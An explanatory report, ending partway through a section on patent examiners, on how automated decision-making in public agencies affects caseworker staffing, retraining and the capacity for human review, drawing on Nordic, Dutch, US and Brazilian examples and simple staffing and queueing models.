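# Automating government decisions: effects on staff, retraining, and the capacity for human oversight

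## How government decisions are divided between software and officials

Public agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a parent receives child benefit, how much tax a worker owes, or whether a driver pays a fine. The officials who handle these cases are called caseworkers. Since the 1960s, agencies have moved more and more of this work into software, and some programmes can now pay a claim before any official looks at it. Governments adopt these systems for speed and consistency, and often because they expect to need fewer staff.

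An automated decision is an official decision about a person or firm that software makes without an official deciding the case. Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as the pension insurer Varma repeats in its *Adoption decision*, a decision is automated if it ends the processing of a matter and no natural person verifies and approves it. Decision support is software that scores, sorts, summarises or recommends while an official makes the decision. The distinction has little to do with how advanced the software is, since a few lines of arithmetic can make automated decisions while a sophisticated AI model may only translate a letter for a caseworker.

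### One claim from application to appeal

Software can act at almost every stage of a Dutch child benefit claim. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the process. The municipality registers a birth, and the population database passes the child's details to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's software prepares an application, which the parents only have to check in a standard case. In 2014 the software decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the software had flagged a possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts. Such cases, which the software cannot settle or passes to a person, are called exceptions. When the child turns 6 or 12, the software adjusts the payment, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

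Most benefits require more information from the claimant than a birth record, so collecting the data takes more work. *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025) describes German software that notifies people claiming unemployment benefit of missing documents and requests proof of childcare, military service or sick pay from the health and pension insurers. Once the data is collected, software applies the rules. For Norwegian sickness benefit, it checks whether the leave has lasted longer than the period the employer pays for and whether the person earned enough, then calculates the benefit from three months of income data.

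A risk score usually determines who looks at a case and leaves the outcome open. The Dutch tax administration receives about 11 million returns a year. Its computers decide about 90% of them, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for a tax official to review.

Software can also draft the decision. Slovenian social work centres receive prefilled decisions on parental and family benefits, which an employee must validate. Software is often allowed to approve applications alone but not to refuse them. The German system stops automatic processing when an application fails, and Norwegian caseworkers assess every denial of sickness benefit. The Finnish benefits agency Kela, however, automates some refusals, such as denying social assistance to a person who has not sent in bank statements, because it automates only matters that it regards as indisputable and counts these among them. It also uses a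 software robot to end unemployment benefits. According to Kela, the robot takes a negative statement by the employment office from the work queue, checks it against the person's other benefits and, if it finds no reason for a different outcome, stops the payments and issues a written decision.

The decision notice is the claimant's main chance to discover an error. In each automated decision, Kela states that software made it and explains how to appeal. Kela now sends more than 80% of its letters only electronically. If the claimant appeals, a person handles the case, often for the first time.

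Few programmes have automated every step of the process. Dubois and Peroni studied the EU countries and Norway and found that Norway used automated decisions most widely. In 2023, software made 61% of Norwegian decisions to grant parental benefit, 51% for old-age pensions and 22% for unemployment benefit. For sickness benefit, they report 26% for 2023 and 70% for December 2024, but the two figures come from different sources, so part of the increase may reflect different ways of counting.

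### Rules, scores and language models

Rule-based systems are the oldest kind and still make most automated benefit decisions. Programmers translate a law into if-then steps and formulas, and the same facts always produce the same result. Even systems this predictable can become hard to inspect. In the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied, programmers had added to old applications for years until even the IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules.

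A predictive score uses statistical patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as fraud or long unemployment. Even a score that is accurate on average can be wrong in an individual case. The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive score to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can review them sooner. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, counts this among the more successful uses of AI in government, but adds that it favours people with common medical conditions.

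Nevada has been developing a language-model tool for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool transcribes the hearing, summarises the evidence and drafts an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human reviewer then accepts or overrides the analysis. This is still decision support, though the reviewer starts from a finished argument for one outcome.

An agency may combine all of these. Kela allows only fixed rules, not machine learning, in its automated decisions. It does use AI to sort attachments and translate documents, and a person checks each translation before it counts in a decision.

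The kind of system affects what a reviewer has to look for. A wrong rule produces the same error in every case it applies to, so officials who find it can correct thousands of decisions at once. With a predictive score, the reviewer needs to find facts about the person that the model did not have. A drafted text may read well but fail to mention the decisive document, and the reviewer can discover this only by checking the case file.

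### Five kinds of oversight work

Human oversight is the work people do to check, correct, suspend or stop an automated system. A reviewer is an official who checks the system's output and can change it. An agency's oversight capacity is the number of reviewers it has and their time, skill, information and authority. An agency has little oversight capacity if it has a large team that cannot change the software's answers, or only one expert to review ten thousand cases.

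The most familiar kind of oversight is checking individual cases before the software's output takes effect. The time this takes grows in proportion to the caseload. The reviewer must know the rules well enough to reach a decision without the software, and must be free to disagree with it. That freedom can be limited in practice. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, summarises a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki that includes the Swedish employment service, where a machine-learning system has helped to allocate support since 2020. Officials there still formally decide who gets more personal help, but disagreeing with the system's recommendation takes them longer than agreeing because they have to write a separate justification. Under a heavy caseload, this checking easily becomes rubber-stamping, the approval of automated outputs without examining them.

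Exceptions take more time and knowledge to handle than routine cases. Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, guidance from the Finnish state's job-market service, describes how processing rules written in advance determine which matters go to an official for case-by-case judgement. The cases officials receive are mostly hard. At Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, one worker could once process more than a hundred sickness cases a day, according to Finér. After Nav automated the easy ones, the number fell below ten because the remaining cases were harder. A system can therefore automate a large share of cases while removing a much smaller share of the work.

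Exceptions also require judgement that caseworkers once developed by handling simpler files. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, based on a research project in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers feel they are losing their specialist knowledge because they no longer use it, a process known as deskilling.

Officials who decide appeals need time to reopen the whole file, legal training, the authority to overturn the result, and software that lets them correct it. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, staff sometimes could not delete a decision that the agency had withdrawn. They could only attach a note that it was wrong, while other agencies kept using the same data. Appeals are also limited to the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest.

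Quality sampling can find errors in cases that nobody complained about. The agency draws finished cases at random, and reviewers decide them again by hand. This takes a modest amount of time, which hardly depends on the caseload. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually put the error rate within about two percentage points of the truth, whether the agency made 20,000 decisions or two million. However, a fault that affects one case in a thousand has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in such a sample. The staff who do this work need a caseworker's skill, some knowledge of statistics, and enough standing to get a faulty rule changed. Kela prepares a quality-assurance document and a quality-control plan before it puts an automated procedure into use, as Kela (2026) records for one unemployment procedure.

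The last kind is monitoring the whole system, with the power to stop it. People look for patterns across all cases, such as a sudden rise in refusals or a group that the software flags too often. This requires data analysts, people who know the benefit, and someone senior enough to switch the system off. Computer Weekly reports that Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a machine-learning model for selecting fraud investigations after the data protection authority intervened. Journalists had shown in November 2024 that the model wrongly singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, among others. An agency can fairly easily suspend a model that selects cases for investigation, but suspending one that decides claims is harder because claimants still need their money and the agency must have enough caseworkers to decide by hand in the meantime.

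### From caseworkers to system designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials who meet citizens and use judgement in their cases "street-level bureaucrats". Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in their influential article *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers in Dutch agencies had first moved these officials behind screens and then begun to remove them.

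Student grants were one of two cases studied. In the early days, the officers who awarded grants knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave some women less than men, on the grounds that a woman could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and the officers, who were still formally responsible, just pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in such detail that the computer made the decisions and the remaining staff mostly typed in forms. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too. Traffic fines, the other case, were similarly automated after 1990, with cameras recording speeding and a central agency's computers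 issuing the fines.

Bovens and Zouridis predicted that such an agency would eventually employ three groups: the system's designers and the legal specialists who work with them, the managers of the process, and the staff who answer questions and handle objections. This scheme clearly provides for appeals, but it is harder to see who would sample decisions for quality, since managers in these organisations, as Zouridis and colleagues later wrote, check only the quantity of production.

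When software replaces caseworkers, its designers must use their own judgement to decide what a vague term in the law means, and their decision then applies to everyone. The grants agency's designers did this with the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Zouridis and colleagues identify data analysts as a newer group with similar discretion. These analysts look for patterns in the records and suggest whom to investigate.

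One argument for automation is that it keeps incidental observations, such as whether an applicant came by car, out of decisions. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors in that research occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. This was an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

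The article's forecast, which covered only large agencies that process standard cases under detailed if-then laws, has held up only in part. The Norwegian figures show that caseworkers still decided most unemployment claims in 2023, in one of the most automated systems in Europe. Later research also found that officials keep some room for judgement, for instance in how they enter information. However, *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) found in data on 549 Dutch inspectors that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had.

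### The staffing question

Agencies usually count staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time. When software takes over routine cases, the agency can move the freed hours to other work or cut posts. Only cutting posts lowers spending, which is called a cashable saving. Kela says it can redirect freed resources to customer advice and support. But *Clear News* (Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, 2026), a translated collection of plain-language Finnish news, reports that perhaps 1,000 people could lose their jobs. It also reports that Kela is buying a system worth almost €600 million to raise the automated share of its decisions from about 20% to about 80%.

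Little is known about what agencies elsewhere did with the time they saved. Dubois and Peroni found promises in strategy papers to use it for complex cases and vulnerable people, but hardly any documents showing that this had happened. Finér reports that automation in Finland, Sweden and Norway made routine work more efficient but brought no quick savings, partly because it created new work. Staff at the Finnish immigration service now spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality assurance and testing.

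New Zealand's union for public servants, the Public Service Association (2026), warned in *Rushed law changes* that job cuts had left the benefits ministry without the resources to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The union has an interest in defending its members' jobs, and its statement includes no measurement of the monitoring. But its concern is plausible, because the people best able to spot errors in benefit decisions are generally those who used to make the decisions, and automation appears to make their jobs unnecessary. It is unclear whether the savings that justify automation come from cutting the same staff who must oversee it.

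## Which jobs shrink, which grow, and how far this has been measured

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, because a machine rarely does everything a job involves. They ask which tasks it can take over and what happens to the rest. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, trace this approach to David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in 2003 that computers mainly replace people in routine tasks and help them in analytical ones.

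### From tasks to staff numbers

Automation can change the number of staff an agency needs in three ways. Software takes over some tasks, which reduces the work left for staff. Each case then costs less, so the agency may handle more of them. The software also creates new tasks, such as testing it and correcting its errors.

In a benefits office, software can take a simple claim from application to payment, but some tasks still need judgement. Schlyter's (2018) slides on social assistance in the Swedish city of Trelleborg list expenses above the standard amount separately, and software is less suited to deciding whether a family needs them. Typists, data-entry clerks and caseworkers who handle simple claims therefore lose the most work, while specialists in unusual claims keep theirs.

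An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose an office decides 60,000 simple claims a year, which take half an hour each, and 40,000 hard ones, which take two hours each. That is 110,000 hours of work, or about 69 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year each. If software takes over all the simple claims, it decides 60% of the cases but removes only 27% of the work, so the office still needs 50 staff. If online applications then bring in a quarter more claims, with the same mix of simple and hard ones, the office needs about 63. Testing the software and sampling its decisions might occupy another six. The office would then have as many staff as before but decide 25% more claims.

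The result depends heavily on the mix of cases. If only 10% of the original claims were hard, the same software would remove 69% of the work. The effect on the number of claims is also uncertain. A cheaper product attracts customers, but the law limits who can receive a benefit. Cheaper decisions therefore lead to more claims only if more eligible people apply or if people apply more often.

### The shift towards expert posts in US agencies

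Pieroni and Rossello Roig looked for a shift from routine to expert work in US federal agencies. They used a score for each occupation's exposure to AI that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. The score is based on a comparison of AI's capabilities with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. A high score means that AI could affect much of the work, but it does not measure whether AI would replace workers or help them.

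Pieroni and Rossello Roig combined these scores with staff records from the US Office of Personnel Management for 23 quarters, from early 2019 to late 2024. An agency's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by the share of staff in each:

$$A_{it} = \sum_o w_{iot}\,a_o$$

Here $a_o$ is the score of occupation $o$, and $w_{iot}$ is the share of agency $i$'s staff who work in that occupation in quarter $t$. The scores stay fixed over the whole period, so an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of occupations changes. The main regression is

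$$\Delta R_{it} = \beta_A\,\Delta A_{it} + \beta_w\,\Delta\ln(\text{salary}_{it}) + \beta_s\,\Delta\ln(\text{headcount}_{it}) + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $R$ is the share of staff in routine posts, a category that covers administrative, clerical and blue-collar work. The equation relates the quarterly change in this share to the change in exposure, allowing for changes in average salary and headcount. The term $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected all agencies in the same quarter, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. A second regression has the same form but uses the share of expert posts, meaning professional and technical ones.

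The coefficient $\beta_A$ for routine posts was −0.301 (standard error 0.030) in the basic version. It shrank to −0.198 (standard error 0.049) when Pieroni and Rossello Roig also controlled for changes in age, education, tenure and type of appointment. In this fuller version, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with a fall of 1.42 percentage points in the routine share and a rise of 1.50 points in the expert share. In an agency with a constant staff of 1,000, those changes would mean about 14 fewer people in routine posts and 15 more in expert posts.

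The finding for experts depends on the definition of an expert. The association was stronger for professionals with at least ten years' service, but it turned negative when Pieroni and Rossello Roig defined experts as the top quarter of earners. They attribute this to the many managers in that group, whose work AI is less able to support.

Pay also became more compressed. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with an increase of 0.0108 in the ratio of median to mean salary, for example from 0.900 to about 0.911. This ratio is usually below one because a few high salaries pull up the mean. Federal pay scales give agencies little freedom to adjust individual salaries, so Pieroni and Rossello Roig attribute the compression to the changing mix of posts. They had no data on pay differences within a grade.

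Pieroni and Rossello Roig stress that none of this measures the use of AI. An agency with five clerks, whose occupation scores 0.2, and five analysts, whose occupation scores 0.8, would have an exposure of 0.5. If it replaced a retiring clerk with another analyst, exposure would rise to 0.56 and the routine share would fall from 50% to 40%, even if nobody there had ever used AI. The regression therefore relates two descriptions of the same change in staff. Pieroni and Rossello Roig reduce the overlap by taking the exposure scores and the job categories from separate sources, and their results hold under several alternative measures of exposure. But the study cannot establish why the mix of staff changed. They also note that Felten's index relies mainly on descriptions of private-sector tasks, so it may overstate how much accountable public work AI could do.

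The averages also hide large differences between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved steadily towards exposed occupations, while the Social Security Administration, which is much closer to a pure benefits office, moved away from them and then partway back.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig add a theoretical model in which AI and routine staff can substitute for each other completely, while AI makes each expert more productive:

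$$T_L = \min[\bar T_L,\ \varphi_L N_L + \varphi_A A] \qquad T_H = \varphi_H N_H(1+\sigma A)$$

$T_L$ and $T_H$ are the amounts of routine and expert work done, $N_L$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of routine and expert staff, and $A$ now stands for the amount of AI. $\bar T_L$ is the most routine work the agency needs, and the Greek letters represent productivity. More AI leads the agency to cut routine posts if it is free to do so. If it also has the budget, it hires more experts, because AI makes each one more productive. These predictions match the data, but they follow largely from the assumptions about what AI can do.

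Pieroni and Rossello Roig write that routine work will always need some human oversight, but the first equation in their model allows an agency with enough AI to do all the routine work with no routine staff. The model keeps people in these posts only through a separate constraint, a minimum number of staff that civil service rules, union agreements or politicians impose. Pieroni and Rossello Roig argue that such minimums can improve results while AI is unreliable, because they stop an agency from cutting staff too early, but waste money if they protect purely routine work for too long.

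### Staff counted before and after automation

A more direct test is to count an office's staff before and after it automates. Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, surveyed 13 state agencies for *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020). Together, the agencies made 121 million automated decisions in 2019, none with AI. Nine said they had been able to reduce the staff working on the automated processes, and ten reported lower costs. All 13 said they had moved resources elsewhere in the agency and that caseworkers could spend more time on complex cases.

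These answers come from the agencies themselves, and almost any agency would like to give them. The auditors also examined three programmes in detail, where the figures are more mixed.

| | Parental benefit | Driving-licence permits | Personal income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases fully automated, 2019 | 56% | 56% | about 90% |
| Number of decisions or cases | 2.6 million in 2014, 3.3 million in 2019 | up 32% from 2011 to 2019 | 6.3 million in 2015, 6.7 million in 2019 |
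| Staff | 19% fewer caseworkers since 2014 | about 70 full-time equivalents throughout | 900 to 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2019, no earlier count |
| Administrative cost | down 23% from 2013 to 2019 | down 9% from 2011 to 2019 | down by half from 2012 to 2019 |

The best comparison is parental benefit, which the Swedish Social Insurance Agency automated in January 2014 and for which it has cost figures from the year before. Software came to make more than half the decisions, but the number of caseworkers fell by less than a fifth. One reason is that the caseload grew. The auditors attribute this growth to greater need and to changes in how parents apply, so automation may not have caused it. Counting the decisions that software made, the agency produced about 57% more decisions per caseworker in 2019 than in 2014, and at that rate it could have handled the 2014 caseload with roughly 36%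 fewer caseworkers. The steps left to caseworkers were also more complex, and some caseworkers found the software hard to trust, so they repeated part of its work.

The Swedish Transport Agency saved on driving-licence permits by handling a third more cases without adding staff. But it automated this work in January 2010, at the same time as it took over the permits from regional authorities, so nobody knows how many people the work required before.

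The income tax figures are a good reason not to credit software with every fall in costs. The tax agency probably automated its first returns in the 1980s, decades before its costs halved. Between 2012 and 2019, it moved staff from personal to company tax returns and changed how it recorded costs internally, and the auditors could not obtain figures to separate the two effects. Much of the work also remained. The equivalent of around 1,000 full-time staff still dealt with these returns when software handled nine out of ten. Incomplete or incorrect forms and taxpayers' written remarks alone took up the equivalent of 340.

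New work also appeared. The three agencies told the auditors that translating legislation into program code was a critical skill for making correct decisions. But Riksrevisionen does not report how many specialists do this work, so their number cannot be compared with the number of caseworker posts saved.

A smaller staff is a real saving only if the decisions remain correct. Riksrevisionen warned that the agencies may have cut manual checks and follow-up too far. In 2016 the Social Insurance Agency examined 1,000 random parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. By October 2020 it had still not decided whether to make extra checks permanent. The cost per decision had fallen by 27% in the meantime, and part of this saving may have come from doing fewer checks.

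The figure for municipal social assistance is more dramatic but less reliable. Trelleborg was the first Swedish municipality to let software decide these claims. The Eticas Foundation, citing the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, reports that the city cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3. But AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation* describes staff moving from paperwork to meetings with claimants. Software decided only about one in three monthly renewal applications. Caseworkers decided the rest and met every first-time applicant in person.

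Automation on this scale can hardly explain a 73% cut. A more likely explanation is that the city reorganised the work at the same time. The "Trelleborg model" moves responsibility for financial aid from the social services department to the employment department, so some of the missing caseworkers may have moved to other jobs in the city.

Other municipalities soon took an interest. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities introduce robots to help social workers*, 12 local authorities joined a first programme to adopt the same or a similar system, and another 13 were starting. But a 2019 survey by the Swedish association of local authorities found that just 8% of municipalities used some automation in this work, and only Trelleborg used it to make decisions.

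Researchers disagree about what happened to the caseworkers' remaining work. Ranerup found in *Digital discretion* that digitalisation improved how Swedish social services staff used their judgement, mainly in terms of ethical, democratic and professional values. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that turning the law into code makes it impossible to keep making the same individual assessments.

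### Time saved without fewer posts

Agencies often report faster processing, which is easier to measure than staffing but can be misleading. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, records that Trelleborg cut claim handling time from ten days to one. This clearly helps people who need money for food and rent. But a claim may spend nine of its ten days waiting in a queue, so the figure is weak evidence of how many hours of work the city saved.

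Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes two internal control units in Brazil's Federal District government whose staff took a course in using free AI chatbots to draft and summarise documents. Average processing time fell by 18.2%, from 17.9 to 14.7 days, in the unit that handles disciplinary cases in the health department. It fell by 50%, from 34 to 17 days, in the unit that reviews contracts and spending in the economic development department. A person reviewed every draft. The teams stayed the same, so no posts disappeared.

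The health unit's result is weak evidence of higher productivity. It processed 1,581 cases in 2024, down from 1,752 the year before, and a smaller caseload would shorten the queue even if everyone worked at the same pace. Gomes estimates that the unit gained capacity for 352 additional cases, but does so by counting every day a case spent in the unit as a day of work. The unit did clear its backlog, and it sent other departments 214 notices about problems to correct, up from 28 in 2023.

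The evidence is stronger for the economic development unit, which processed 336 cases instead of 256 and wrote 122 technical reports instead of 66. But the unit had also changed its leadership and reorganised its workflow, and Gomes acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of AI. He was also evaluating his own work, since he had devised the method, taught the course and managed both units.

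Some agencies automate because they cannot hire enough staff. UiPath, a company that sells automation software, says that the Swedish municipality of Strängnäs needed more social workers to help unemployed residents find jobs but could not hire them. The municipality automated much of the paperwork, and existing staff spent the time they saved on meeting residents. UiPath has an interest in reporting a success, but the motive is plausible and would not lead to job cuts.

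In one large British survey, most public-service managers and professionals had used AI, but few had changed how their teams worked. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports a survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, a trade union for managers and professionals in public service. The Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, ran it in August and September 2025 with the union's support, and describes the project as editorially independent. Of those surveyed, 63% had used AI, but nine-tenths of those who had encountered it at work mentioned only basic, personal uses. Just 27% had tried to improve their team's work with AI, and 18% said that others had adopted what they introduced.

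Only 29% of the union members surveyed said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and 49% were at least moderately concerned about its use in their department. Of the 1,087 who explained their concerns, 56% described harm that might happen, often to jobs and skills, and 3% described something that had already gone wrong. Respondents chose to take part, and most were fairly senior. The survey is useful evidence of how managers use AI and what they worry about, but it did not count posts, so it cannot show whether AI has reduced the number of clerical jobs.

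Estimates of what automation could save are far larger than the savings in these cases. Otto and Donaghy cite a team led by the Alan Turing Institute, which calculated in 2024 that saving one minute on each complex transaction in British government would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. Saving time does not always save money. If 500 officials each save five minutes a day, the total equals about five full-time posts, but the agency can cut posts only if it reorganises the work so that fewer people do all of it.

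### Redeployment, attrition and dismissal

An agency can reduce a team by moving people to other work (redeployment), by not replacing those who resign or retire (attrition), or by dismissing them. The choice affects oversight because a caseworker who has moved to another team can still be asked about an odd decision, and might return if the software failed. The head of the Swedish driving-licence department told the auditors that the department did not have enough caseworkers to process all its applications by hand. An agency in this position would need its redeployed caseworkers back quickly after a failure.

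Redeployment has the best evidence. All 13 Swedish agencies reported it in some form, Trelleborg moved staff towards meetings with claimants, and the Brazilian teams took on more work of other kinds. The nine Swedish agencies that reduced staff in their automated processes could have done so in any of the three ways. In the United States, Pieroni and Rossello Roig think natural turnover probably explains much of the shift, because employment protections make it hard to dismiss staff quickly. But they had only totals for each occupation, so they could not tell whether a particular clerk had retired, retrained or lost their job.

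Dismissals are much harder to find in these cases. This may be because most of the agencies had strong employment protection, growing caseloads or both, which made it easy to find other work for staff. An agency that has to cut its budget quickly may behave differently, and the US data end in 2024, before the large federal staff cuts of 2025.

Attrition is gentler than dismissal, but the agency has little control over who leaves. When the town of Kungsbacka introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers quit in protest, and most never came back. They doubted that automated decisions were legal, and feared that a focus on getting claimants into work would make them miss other problems, such as a child in difficulty. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not introduced fully automated decisions, so it still needed people to decide claims but had lost most of its experienced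 caseworkers.

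## How many people oversight takes

Software usually takes over the quick cases first, so it removes a smaller share of the work than of the cases, and the cases left to staff take longer on average. Suppose that 80% of cases take a caseworker 15 minutes and the other 20% take 90 minutes. A hundred cases then take 3,000 minutes, of which the quick ones account for 1,200. If software decides all the quick cases, it removes 40% of the work, and the average time staff spend on a case rises from 30 minutes to 90.

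A manager who sets staffing by the number of cases can easily cut too many posts. Suppose software decides 80% of an office's caseload, and the hard cases left over take 90 minutes each. An office with 100 caseworkers would still need 60 of them. If it kept only 20, each would have 30 minutes per case. Old productivity targets also leave too little time, since a caseworker who used to finish 16 cases in an eight-hour day will now finish about five.

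### A staffing formula

Automated decisions need staff too. Reviewers check the cases that the software flags, decide appeals, and recheck a random sample of decisions. The hours this takes in a year, $H$, and the number of staff, $N$, are

$$H = D\,(f\,t_f + a\,t_a + s\,t_s) \qquad N = \frac{H}{h}$$

Here $D$ is the number of decisions a year, and $f$, $a$ and $s$ are the shares of cases that are flagged, appealed and sampled. Each $t$ is the number of hours one case of that type takes, and $h$ is the number of productive hours one person works in a year. The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from any real agency.

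| Work | Share of 1,000,000 decisions | Cases | Hours per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 5% | 50,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 |
| Appeals | 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| Quality sample | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 75,000 | | 70,000 |

If each person works 1,200 productive hours, the agency needs about 58 staff, or one for every 17,000 decisions. Appeals take up more than half of their time. Doubling the appeal rate would require 33 more people, while doubling the quality sample would require four. The formula does not include the analysts and testers who monitor the system as a whole. Their number depends mostly on how many systems the agency runs and how often the rules change.

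The 1,200 hours allow for leave, illness, training and meetings. At 1,600 hours, 44 people could do the same work, so an agency can make a team look large enough by assuming that its members spend little time on anything else. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, a 2026 report by the American news outlet NOTUS, describes a similarly demanding target. The US Department of Veterans Affairs expects its claims staff to spend 80% of their working hours actively on cases, which is about 1,660 hours of a standard American working year. Employees complained that training, meetings with supervisors and computer failures counted against them.

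If the agency in the example has only 40 staff, they can work 48,000 hours, which is 22,000 fewer than it needs. Appeals and the quality sample together take 45,000 hours, so if the agency protects them, only 3,000 hours remain for the 50,000 flagged cases. Each case then gets 3.6 minutes instead of 30. A 31% shortage of staff therefore cuts the time for each flagged case by 88%, though the agency's records would still show that a person had reviewed every one.

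The agency may not even save the missing hours, because rushed cases could lead to more appeals. If one in five led to an additional appeal, the 10,000 new appeals would take 20,000 hours.

### Queues near full workload

The agency could instead give each flagged case its full 30 minutes and let the others wait. Its reviewers would then finish 6,000 flagged cases in the first year and leave 44,000. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases finished each year, which here is more than seven years.

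Even 58 staff would be too few to prevent long waits, because cases do not arrive evenly. For a single reviewer with randomly arriving cases and varying review times, the standard formula for the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,t$$

where $t$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With 30-minute reviews, a case waits two hours on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. The wait rises to 4.5 hours at 90%, 9.5 hours at 95% and almost 50 hours at 99%. The reason is that reviewers cannot save up the idle time of a quiet day for a busy one. When they have little spare time, each backlog takes longer to clear and often meets the next one.

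A team that shares one queue can work closer to its limit, because whoever is free takes the next case. But its waiting times still rise steeply near full workload, and they grow without limit if more work keeps arriving than the team can do. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models such a team, a pool of experts who handle the tasks that an AI system passes on, and assumes that each additional task in the queue adds at least as much delay as the one before. If the agency in the example wanted its staff to be busy no more than 90% of the time, it would need 65 people.

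Demand for benefits can also surge far above normal levels. During the pandemic, some US state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). One state estimated that it needed at least three times its usual staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants nationwide waited over a month for their benefits. Ho and colleagues use these delays to argue for well-tested automation, since an understaffed agency that decides every claim by hand also harms claimants.

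Some designs limit reviewers' workload so that they do not have to hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the total time reviewers spend on AI output in each period, for example 100 hours a week, with any further work left to wait. This protects the quality of each review, but the wait grows without limit if work keeps arriving faster than the cap allows. In 2013, the US Social Security Administration limited each of its judges to 960 decisions a year. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, cite this limit as a sign that the agency recognised the danger of judges deciding too many cases.

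Without a cap, a busy reviewer has a reason to check less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models someone who decides how long to spend on an AI draft while other tasks wait. In a simplified form of the model, the reviewer chooses the checking time $r$ that minimises

$$K\pi e^{-\kappa r} + \theta r$$

where $\pi$ is the risk of an error that checking could remove, $K$ is the loss if the error escapes, $\kappa$ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and $\theta$ is the cost of making other tasks wait. Checking is worthwhile only if $\pi$ is greater than $\theta/(\kappa K)$. If congestion doubles the cost of waiting, this threshold doubles as well. A reviewer who used to check every draft with a 5% risk of error would then check only those above 10%, without being careless or lazy.

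### The threshold for flagging

An agency short of reviewers can also set the software to flag fewer cases. In the example, 40 staff could give every flagged case its full 30 minutes if the software flagged 0.6% of decisions instead of 5%. There would be no backlog, and the software would appear from the statistics to have improved.

Many systems give each output a confidence score and flag those below a threshold for review. In *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), Yorke tested how the resulting workload depends on technical settings. Eight configurations of OpenAI's older GPT-4o model sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The configurations differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason before answering. Their accuracy, measured against labels by human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share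 of outputs with a confidence score below 0.99 ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. If reviewing each flagged output took half an hour, a million outputs would require 4 reviewers at the lowest rate and 171 at the highest.

The smaller workload came with many more unchecked errors. Under the default configuration, the rule would send reviewers 360 of every 1,000 outputs and miss about 105 wrong labels. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule would send only 9 outputs and miss about 310 wrong labels.

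Yorke warns that the scores may not represent the model's confidence in its final answer. When the model reasoned first, the procedure could take the score from a point before the answer appeared. Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs, and sorting questions by topic is different from deciding a benefit claim. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems, but they give an agency good reason to test its own flagging rule before deciding how many reviewers to employ, and again after any change to the software.

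Flagging cases for review when several configurations give different labels would not solve the problem. In Yorke's experiment, reviewers would have received 24% of the questions. On 191 of the other 908, all eight configurations gave the same label, but it differed from the human one.

### Review time and the quality of decisions

Giving reviewers less time does little harm if they decide just as well. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether this holds for US patent examiners, who must decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The US Patent Office gives examiners 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 but 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, a simpler field, the time falls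 from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

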